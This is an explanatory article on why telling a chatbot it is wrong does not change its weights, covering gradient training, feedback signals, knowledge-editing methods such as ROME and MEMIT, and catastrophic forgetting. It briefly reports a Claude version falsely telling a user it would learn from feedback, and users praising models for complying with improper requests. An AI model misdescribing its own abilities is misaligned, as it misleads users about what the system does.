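# Why a language model that is told it is wrong cannot simply be retrained on the correction

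## How a model is trained, frozen and corrected

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one word after another. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it reads before it answers. The context includes the user's question and the conversation so far. When a user tells a chatbot that an answer is wrong, the complaint becomes part of the context, and the chatbot usually apologises and tries again, but its weights don't change. The next user to ask the question starts a new conversation that doesn't include the complaint, and gets the same wrong answer.

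Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, thanked the blogger Ludditus (2026) for a correction and called such things valuable to learn. When Ludditus asked whether it would know the answer if someone raised the same question later, Kimi replied, "I don't actually learn or retain information from our conversations". Chatbots are not always this accurate about themselves. An early version of Claude told another blogger, Boucher, "I will keep using such critiques and feedback to guide my development." Boucher wrote to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and a support agent explained that Claude was adapting only to the information in that conversation's context. Both chatbots produced their replies by predicting one word after another, without inspecting their weights.

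Companies also use the context to supply information that the weights lack. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. The models' training data ended before these events, so Anthropic described them in a notice (reproduced in Willison, 2026) in the system prompt, a block of text that the company places ahead of the conversation. The memory features of chatbots work similarly. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model consults like an attached file. A company can easily delete a harmful document supplied in this way, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety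 Evaluations Break* (2026) points out.

### How training changes the weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At the start of training, a model completes it more or less at random. After training on millions of sentences, the model gives most of the probability to words such as "right", "around" or "back".

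Training expresses each error as a number, the loss. For next-word prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "right" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at 0.8 it is about 0.2. To bring the loss down, the trainer needs to know which way to move each weight, and backpropagation supplies this. The procedure starts from the loss and works back through the model's layers, computing for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. This rate is the weight's gradient. Every weight then takes one small step in the opposite direction, the gradient step:

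new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number the trainer chooses. Suppose a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. Because the gradient is positive, raising the weight would increase the error, so the step lowers it by 0.01 × 2, to 0.78. Training consists of many such steps, each on a new batch of examples.

When a user asks a question, only the prediction half of this process runs, and no loss or gradient is computed. *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production* (Denneman, 2024) explains that the model uses the same parameters (weights) to compute every answer.

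A language model uses the same weights for every user and every subject, and the update rule accounts only for the current examples. An update that makes the correct date of a battle more probable also changes weights the model uses to answer questions about cooking, contract law and programming. Whether those answers get worse depends on the size of the update and the other examples in the batch. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

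A conversation that contains a correction also isn't ready to use as training data. If the trainer applies next-word prediction to the whole transcript, the model's wrong answer becomes more probable, along with its apology. A person or program first has to check that the user was right, then turn the exchange into an example in which the right answer directly follows the question.

Goedecke writes in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that updating a released model is mechanically straightforward, since a company could keep feeding user input through its existing training pipeline. The hard part is making the model better rather than worse, because training runs can get stuck or head in a bad direction, and people have to notice and intervene.

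### From pretraining to the next release

Training a commercial model starts with pretraining on a huge body of text, which gives the model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these are ideal responses from people or from existing models. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Preference tuning has a similar aim but trains the model directly on examples of liked and disliked answers.

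OpenAI then tests a candidate model on sets of questions, asks experienced staff to spend time with it, checks its safety and finally gives it to a small number of users. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and may test several. Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final checkpoints unless it states otherwise. Results from the final checkpoints also apply to the released product until the company ships another version, because the product uses the same weights that the testers examined.

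Meanwhile the company collects training material for that version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells individual users that their conversations may be used for training unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, the entire conversation may still be used. Until August 2025, Anthropic trained only on feedback that users submitted. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported that it then extended training to the chats of consumers whose settings allow it. Neither company trains on its business customers' conversations by default, though Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for chats on which those customers send feedback.

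A correction can reach the weights only if the company selects it for a later version. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly its first year. Goedecke guesses that the large laboratories train continuously internally and release selected checkpoints. Some products are updated much more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains code models on its users' reactions several times a day. This comes close to continual learning, in which a model repeatedly takes in new data while keeping what it learned before, but it remains unusual. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a comment on a paper about a model that adjusts itself, still describes language models as normally trained and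 then frozen.

### Limiting what an update changes

Trainers have ways to confine an update to part of a model. One is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of width 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4 per cent. Transformer likens the adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that no manageable number of notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While it is in place, it can affect answers on any subject, so a small adapter does not guarantee a narrow change.

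Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so each gradient step has to reduce the error on both old and new examples. It protects only the behaviour the old examples cover, and the extra examples add computation to every update.

A further safeguard is to measure how far the model has moved. KL divergence does this by comparing the new model's output probabilities with the old one's. At a given point in a text, it is the sum over all possible next words of

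new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

The divergence between two identical models is zero. If the old model gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "around" 0.2, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.22. In reinforcement learning, trainers often subtract a multiple of this figure from the reward, so a change in behaviour raises the total only if it adds more reward than the penalty for drift takes away.

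It also matters which version of the model produced the examples. On-policy data come from the version being trained, as when OpenAI rates a model's new answers and updates the model on those ratings. A log of last month's conversations usually comes from an older version. The complaints in it may be about mistakes the current model no longer makes, and the log contains nothing about the current model's new mistakes.

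### What users' reactions tell a trainer

A written correction is the most informative kind of feedback, because it identifies the fault and often supplies the right answer. But the user may be mistaken, lying or expressing a personal wish. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe suits this user, but the model should not give one to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a language model sort negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9 per cent as applying to all future users with the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these classifications and marked 86.1 per cent as correct.

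If a user says only "that's wrong", the trainer still has to work out what the model should have said. A user who repeats or rewords a request probably did not get what they wanted, but their original wording may have been the problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns. GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time, detected only about 36 per cent of the feedback in full conversations, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were actually feedback. Newer models may well do better.

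A click on the thumbs-down button is a clearer signal. In OpenAI's experience, it usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the user disliked a fact, the tone or a refusal. Praise needs equally careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, and when they inspected them, they saw users praising the model for complying with improper requests.

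In a code editor, users accept or reject suggestions as they work, so the service gets feedback without users having to rate suggestions separately. Accepted code looked right to the programmer at the time but may still fail later, and a programmer may reject a suggestion only because they had a different plan.

A user who says nothing may be satisfied, may have missed the error or may have given up. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely give explicit feedback. They tried to make up for this with mouse movements and webcam estimates of where people were looking. With data from 59 paid workers, a model's accuracy in predicting people's preferences rose from 55 to 64 per cent. More than a third of the predictions were still wrong, and the method requires a camera pointed at the user.

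Researchers disagree about how much of this is worth training on. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini answers that had drawn complaints, along with the complaints, and had it rewrite the answers. They then fine-tuned small models on 20,000 of the rewrites. Training on rewrites from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, raised Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises, from 6.09 to 6.86. But it lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, from 26.0 to 23.4. Training instead on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to the same prompts without seeing the complaints raised the MT-Bench score less, to 6.38, but slightly raised the WildBench score, to 28.0. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that complaints train a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which does harm when the instructions are already clear.

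Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute much of this kind of result to the scoring. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller. These figures are approximate, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on the real data. When only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, a strong AI judge preferred it just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller.

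A bias of this kind could well hide the value of feedback when a judge compares two answers to the same question. It doesn't explain Vicuna's loss on WildBench as easily, because the questions there were not the ones users had complained about. The revising models also had the feedback in their context. Their success is good evidence that corrections contain useful information, but it doesn't show whether a gradient step can store it safely.

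A company that wants to train a correction into a model must settle five questions. Does the fix change the faulty answer however a user words the question, without changing other answers? Does the model keep its old abilities? Can the company trust the feedback, given that users make mistakes, enjoy agreement and sometimes lie? How much computing and staff time does the update take, and how much privacy do users lose? Can anyone test the new weights before they reach the public or the next update replaces them?

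## Writing one corrected fact into the weights

The simplest case is correcting a single fact when the trainer already has the right answer. Suppose that Halvern, a fictional lift maker, has just replaced its chief executive, Ruth Adler, with Tomas Berg. A chatbot still names Adler, and a user replies, "That's wrong, she left last month." The user is right but doesn't name Berg, so someone has to find his name and write a training example, such as "The chief executive of Halvern is Tomas Berg."

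The trainer must also decide which other answers should change with the correction and which should stay as they are.

| Question | Old answer | Right answer now |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Halvern? | Ruth Adler | Tomas Berg |
| Who runs Halvern these days? | Ruth Adler | Tomas Berg |
| Which company does Tomas Berg run? | None | Halvern |
| Where did Halvern's chief executive study? | Vienna | Lund |
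| Who ran Halvern in 2020? | Ruth Adler | Ruth Adler |
| Where is Halvern's head office? | Oslo | Oslo |
| Who runs Korda, a rival lift maker? | Mei Tan | Mei Tan |

The training sentence covers only the first row. Unless the trainer adds examples for the other rows, whether the model answers them correctly depends on how it stores facts. Model editing, or knowledge editing, is the attempt to change chosen facts without retraining the whole model.

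### ROME: finding a fact and changing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the first influential method of targeted editing. ROME builds on an experiment about where a model stores facts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately.

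The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model completed the sentence with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original vector at one token in one layer, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs in the middle layers. The researchers inferred that these MLPs retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

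ROME treats one weight table in such an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The vector that enters the table is the key, k, and represents the subject. The vector that leaves it, Wk, is the value, and carries what the model recalls about the subject. Editing Halvern's chief executive takes three steps:

1. Compute the key. The program runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Halvern", and averages the vectors that reach W at the end of the name.
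2. Find the new value. An optimisation searches for a vector v that, in place of W's normal output, leads the model to complete "The chief executive of Halvern is" with "Tomas Berg". It also penalises KL divergence from the old predictions for "Halvern is a", so that Halvern remains a lift company.
3. Change the table, so that k now produces v:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and W's current output. C is a table of how the components of ordinary keys vary together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text. The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The top of the fraction multiplies a column by a row, which produces a full table, and the bottom is a single number. A table made this way has rank one, which gives the method its name. The update has the same form as a LoRA adapter of width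 1.

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v. For another subject, with key q, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). Suppose Halvern's key is (1, 0), Korda's key is (0.6, 0.8), and C is the identity table, which leaves vectors unchanged. Korda's output then moves by 60 per cent of Halvern's change, and the model may start to name Berg as the head of Korda too. Real keys have thousands of components, which makes subjects easier to keep apart, but the risk is still greatest for subjects with similar keys.

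A successful edit doesn't prove that the tracing experiment found the one place where the fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between what tracing locates and what editing can change.

### From one edit to ten thousand

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. It places the keys of all the new facts side by side as the columns of a table K, and the outputs the editor wants as the columns of a table M. The change to W is then

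change in W = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

M − WK is again the gap between wanted and current outputs. C again describes the keys of existing facts, but now includes a multiplier, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect them. ROME forces the new output to be exact, whereas MEMIT allows small errors on new facts to reduce errors on old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

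To test such methods, the ROME researchers built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert. They chose false statements because the unedited model gives them a low probability, which makes the edit harder. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the original one, and the researchers repeat this comparison with reworded prompts. They also test neighbours, which are similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, to check that the original answer remains more probable. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

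| Model and method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning, one edit | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one edit | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME repeated for 10,000 edits | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

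Plain fine-tuning inserted the fact but made many of the model's answers about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME almost entirely avoided this when making a single edit, but after 10,000 successive edits it scored about 50% on every measure, the same as choosing between the two answers at random. MEMIT inserted nearly all 10,000 facts, and its score on neighbouring subjects fell by about ten points.

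These scores overstate how well the edits work, because they compare the probabilities of only two answers. A model can score well without producing the right answer or writing truthfully about the subject afterwards. When the researchers used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A model edited to name Berg could similarly make up false details about his career.

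MEMIT also can't accept two different answers for the same subject and relation, and its designers say it doesn't cover reasoning about time. The editor can use it to replace Adler with Berg, but not to record that Adler ran Halvern until last month. Even an accurate correction could therefore make the model answer the question about 2020 wrongly.

### Facts that should change but don't

When a company appoints a new chief executive, the answers to some questions that never mention the appointment also change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests for such consequences with 4,000 edits and an average of 19 to 27 follow-up questions per edit. It counts only successful edits, and only questions whose original answer the model had given correctly. Failures in the test therefore came from the edit's effects on related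 facts, not from a failed edit or a gap in the model's earlier knowledge.

Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy in every setting. An edit to "Halvern" would probably also work for "Halvern Group". Accuracy was much lower on questions that combine two facts. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was about 38 per cent both for questions that start from the edited subject, such as where Halvern's chief executive studied, and for questions that lead to it, such as who runs the company that made a particular lift. Across models and methods, average accuracy on all the follow-up questions ranged from 38 to 66 per cent.

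After ROME edited facts about randomly chosen subjects in GPT-J, the model correctly answered 53.8 per cent of questions about the logical consequences, but only 5.5 per cent when the subjects were popular. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update. If so, correcting a model about who runs a famous company would be harder than correcting it about who runs Halvern.

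The researchers also examined 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. The model kept the old answer in only about a fifth of them. It gave an evasive answer such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and another wrong answer or unrelated text in about a third. An incomplete edit can therefore make the model's answer to a related question worse than it was with the outdated fact.

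*ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts it implies. For Halvern, one rule might be that anyone who runs a company also works there, which yields a second fact to insert. Every correction then requires more edits to the weights, and the rules cover only consequences that someone has thought to describe.

A more basic problem is that a model trained on a fact in one order may be unable to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the correct name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time. When given the name and asked for the description, it was correct 0.1 per cent of the time. Adding other facts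 in both orders did not help, and neither did changing the model's size or the training settings. A model trained on "The chief executive of Halvern is Tomas Berg" may therefore fail to answer "Which company does Tomas Berg run?"

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but the parent's celebrity child only 33 per cent. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers could not see what GPT-4 had been trained on. A simple remedy for a single correction is to write the fact in both directions and train on both sentences, or to make two edits. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to general training in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained the model on each text both forwards and in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and it did far better on reversed questions.

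Models had much less difficulty when the new fact was in their context. GPT-4 could reverse a statement it had just read. In the ripple-effects test, Cohen and colleagues preceded each question with a sentence that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. On LLaMA, this scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME. The model could work out many consequences of a fact it had read that it missed when ROME had written the fact into its weights.

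### Answers that change when they shouldn't

The neighbour test in CounterFact covers other subjects, such as Korda, but not other facts about Halvern, which are more exposed because they share Halvern's key. Cohen and colleagues tested unrelated facts about the edited subject, using questions that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly before the edit. The model still answered only 37.6 per cent of them correctly after ROME edits and 39.1 per cent after MEMIT edits. An editor who has changed Halvern's chief executive therefore has reason to check the model's answer about the company's head office before checking anything about Korda.

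Ordinary gradient training can also change answers unrelated to the new text. In the Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. One text described vermilion as the colour most often associated with joy. After training on it, a model generated the claim that polluted water was often muddy brown, "but it can also be vermilion", and began using the word for sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker on questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

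The trainer can estimate this risk from the probability the model gives the key word before training. Spillover was common when that probability was below about one in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. The pattern held in three families of models, and showing a model a text three times was enough to produce it. The name of a newly appointed chief executive would often fall below the threshold, so the main danger would be that the model gives Berg's name when asked about other companies' leaders.

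Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds sentences before the surprising word to make it more predictable. This cut the typical spillover by 75 per cent in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in the smaller Gemma and Llama models. The second discards the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes. In PaLM 2 it reduced spillover by 96 per cent, while the model still learned the text and became no worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. The researchers could not explain why this works. Both results come from inserting at most two texts, so they don't show what would happen with a steady flow of corrections.

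Training on new facts can also make a model more likely to invent answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorted fine-tuning examples by whether the model probably already knew the fact. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and it became more prone to false answers as it learned them. The problem grew with the share of unknown facts in the training data. Removing those facts helped, but that isn't an option when the goal is to teach the model a new fact about Berg.

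Later work offers explanations. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models start giving confident false answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learn facts about familiar ones. Fine-tuning on new people must first undo this confidence, which takes many steps. Meanwhile, the model quickly loses facts about the people it learned earlier. Replaying earlier training data only partly prevented the loss. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links the false answers to the kind of spillover that Sun and colleagues measured, in which newly learned names become more probable in unrelated contexts. It also notes that most earlier experiments mixed several types of knowledge, so how large the effect is for any one kind of correction remains uncertain.

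### Thousands of edits, one after another

Companies often change their leaders, so a working system would have to edit the same weights repeatedly. MEMIT made its 10,000 edits together, which is easier because the formula can balance them against each other. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits in sequence. At first the model gradually lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts. Then it broke down abruptly, and with ROME a single edit sometimes caused the breakdown. MEMIT lasted longer, but its scores on neighbouring facts also fell continuously.

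AlphaEdit, a later method, tries to prevent this by restricting each change to directions that the keys of existing facts hardly use. In the earlier example, it would look for a change that alters the output for Halvern's key but barely changes the output for Korda's. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested it alongside other editors under more realistic conditions, in which the models wrote full answers and another model judged their meaning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME's scores fell towards zero as the edits accumulated. AlphaEdit remained stable, scoring 69.5 per cent on edited questions and 55.5 per cent on reworded ones, but only 8.6 per cent on implied facts.

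The results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, include the scores before editing. SCR, the last method in the table, does not change the weights and instead supplies relevant facts in the context.

| After sequential edits | Edited question | Reworded | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
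| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model already did poorly on the unrelated questions, so AlphaEdit's 8.0 is a loss of about half, not nine-tenths. After 100 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit could still solve mathematical problems almost as well as before, while the one edited with ROME had lost nearly all of that ability. Reasoning created a further difficulty, because an edited model could produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact as it worked through the problem. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls this shallow success "surface compliance".

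Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the collapse comes from the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest variation was more than 100 million times the smallest. An edit that looks small overall can be enormous compared with the normal variation in a direction where the vectors hardly vary. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows with their number. Larger distortions accompanied worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but the relationship was not clear for AlphaEdit. The researchers don't rule out better editors.

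Several 2026 methods do last longer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weight table by a rotation instead of adding to it, and tests this over 4,000 successive edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines a normalisation step that can make an editor steadier as edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) inserted 500 free-text corrections one at a time and kept accuracy close to the original on three general language tasks, while older methods quickly collapsed. Those tasks are short classification exercises, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, so they don't test whether the model still places Halvern's head office in Oslo. Progress is also uneven. RoSE, an editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), led its rivals on Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 successive edits, with an overall score of 67.3 per cent, but fell to 59.2 per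 cent at 40.

Ordinary fine-tuning has not solved the problem either. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, trained invented facts into a LoRA adapter on a small model. The model stated 71 to 79 per cent of them when the prompt matched the training, but only 39 to 41 per cent when they reworded the question. They also found that tests on unrelated facts did not detect false corrections, because these barely affected anything except their targets. A trainer who gets a clean result on such a test can conclude that the edit did little damage, but still can't tell whether Berg really got the job.

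*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested ways to update a model using real changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Each update had 500 changed facts, and answers were scored from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct text. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new facts while holding it close to its own earlier predictions, lowered the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three updates. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did best among the methods that changed the weights, but its average gain was only 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. A method that rewrote the model's prompt scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but it also lost some accuracy on the unchanged ones.

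As of late 2026, a trainer can write Berg's name into the weights of a small open model, and recent editing methods can repeat the operation hundreds of times without ruining the model. The trainer still has to add separate training examples for the reversed question and the implied facts, and afterwards check every other fact about Halvern. Supplying the fact in the context avoids most of this work, but the model then has to process a longer text for each answer.

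## Learning something new and losing the old

Retraining a model to correct the name of one company's chief executive mainly risks damaging what it knows about that company. A larger update, such as a month of corrections or training on a new task, can damage abilities unrelated to the new material. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, after teaching a small neural network to add.

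### The addition experiment

They first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 6 and 8 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and tested it on both sets after each round. The network learned the twos easily, but after a single round of them it could no longer answer the ones properly, and its output was often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

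Their second experiment compared the network with people. In an earlier memory study, volunteers had learned a list of pairs and then a second list that paired the same first items with new partners. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first, but the network had lost almost all of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the network's size and learning rate, giving it extra practice on the first list and freezing some of its weights, but none of this helped enough. When they trained it on both lists together, it learned both without difficulty.

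A year later, Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in several types of network. Researchers generally credit these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention, according to French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999).

### A model with two weights

The same thing happens in a model small enough to work out by hand. It has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and takes two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), as input. Its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights start at w = (1, 0). For an old input, (1, 0), the model correctly outputs 1. For a new input, (0.8, 0.6), it outputs 0.8, but the right answer is 0.

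Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w·x − target)². Its gradient is then the error (output minus target) multiplied by the input. With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step on the new example gives

new w = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The new answer is now exactly 0, because 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0. But the old answer has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The size of the fall follows from a general rule for this model:

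change in old answer = −learning rate × error on new example × (old input · new input)

The last term is the overlap between the two inputs, which here is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The old answer therefore changes by −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. If the new input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the old answer would have stayed at 1. ROME's edit to Halvern changed the answer about Korda because their keys also overlapped.

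The model can fit both examples. With w = (1, −4/3), it outputs 1 for the old input and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for the new one. Training on the new example alone never reaches these weights, because the error is zero after the first step and the weights stop changing. Alternating between the two examples reaches them.

| Training so far | Weights | Old answer (should be 1) | New answer (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
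| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| One step on the new example | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Then one step on the old example | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.51 |
| Ten such pairs of steps | (1, −1.32) | 1 | 0.01 |

Each pair of steps removes 36 per cent of the remaining error, so learning the new answer without losing the old one takes about 20 steps instead of one.

In a large network, this rule applies to gradients instead of inputs. A small training step on a new example also improves the answer to an old one if their gradients point in similar directions, worsens it if they point in opposite directions, and barely changes it if they are at right angles.

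### Forgetting in language models

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether much larger networks behave the same way. The researchers fine-tuned BLOOMZ, a family of open language models, on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, writing explanations and writing headlines. Training on each task included no examples from the earlier ones. The researchers tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They defined forgetting as the percentage by which scores fell below the model's original score, averaged over the five stages.

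| Size of BLOOMZ model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after five tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion weights | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 |

Larger models seem to forget more because their scores start higher, an explanation Luo and colleagues also suggest. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 per cent, and all four models ended near that level. The largest had started furthest above it, so its score fell the most. The smallest started only two points above chance, so the exam could hardly detect any forgetting in it.

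The losses extended beyond the exam to reading comprehension, where the largest model's score fell from 48.8 to 33.1. Earlier fine-tuning on varied instructions reduced the loss. On MMLU, LLaMA fell from 37.3 to 24.1, while Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 such instructions, fell from 39.3 to 29.9. Mixing 10,000 of those instructions into LLaMA's new training also helped. On the humanities questions, its score fell from 34.7 to 30.0 with the mixture and to 26.8 without it.

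### Knowledge the model still has

A lower test score doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by inventing 200,000 people and giving each a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on answering questions about the same people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in its earlier training data. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

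The researchers then briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining included none of the tested facts, so the model could answer correctly only if it had kept them. It got 96 per cent right, even after it had finished training on the new people.

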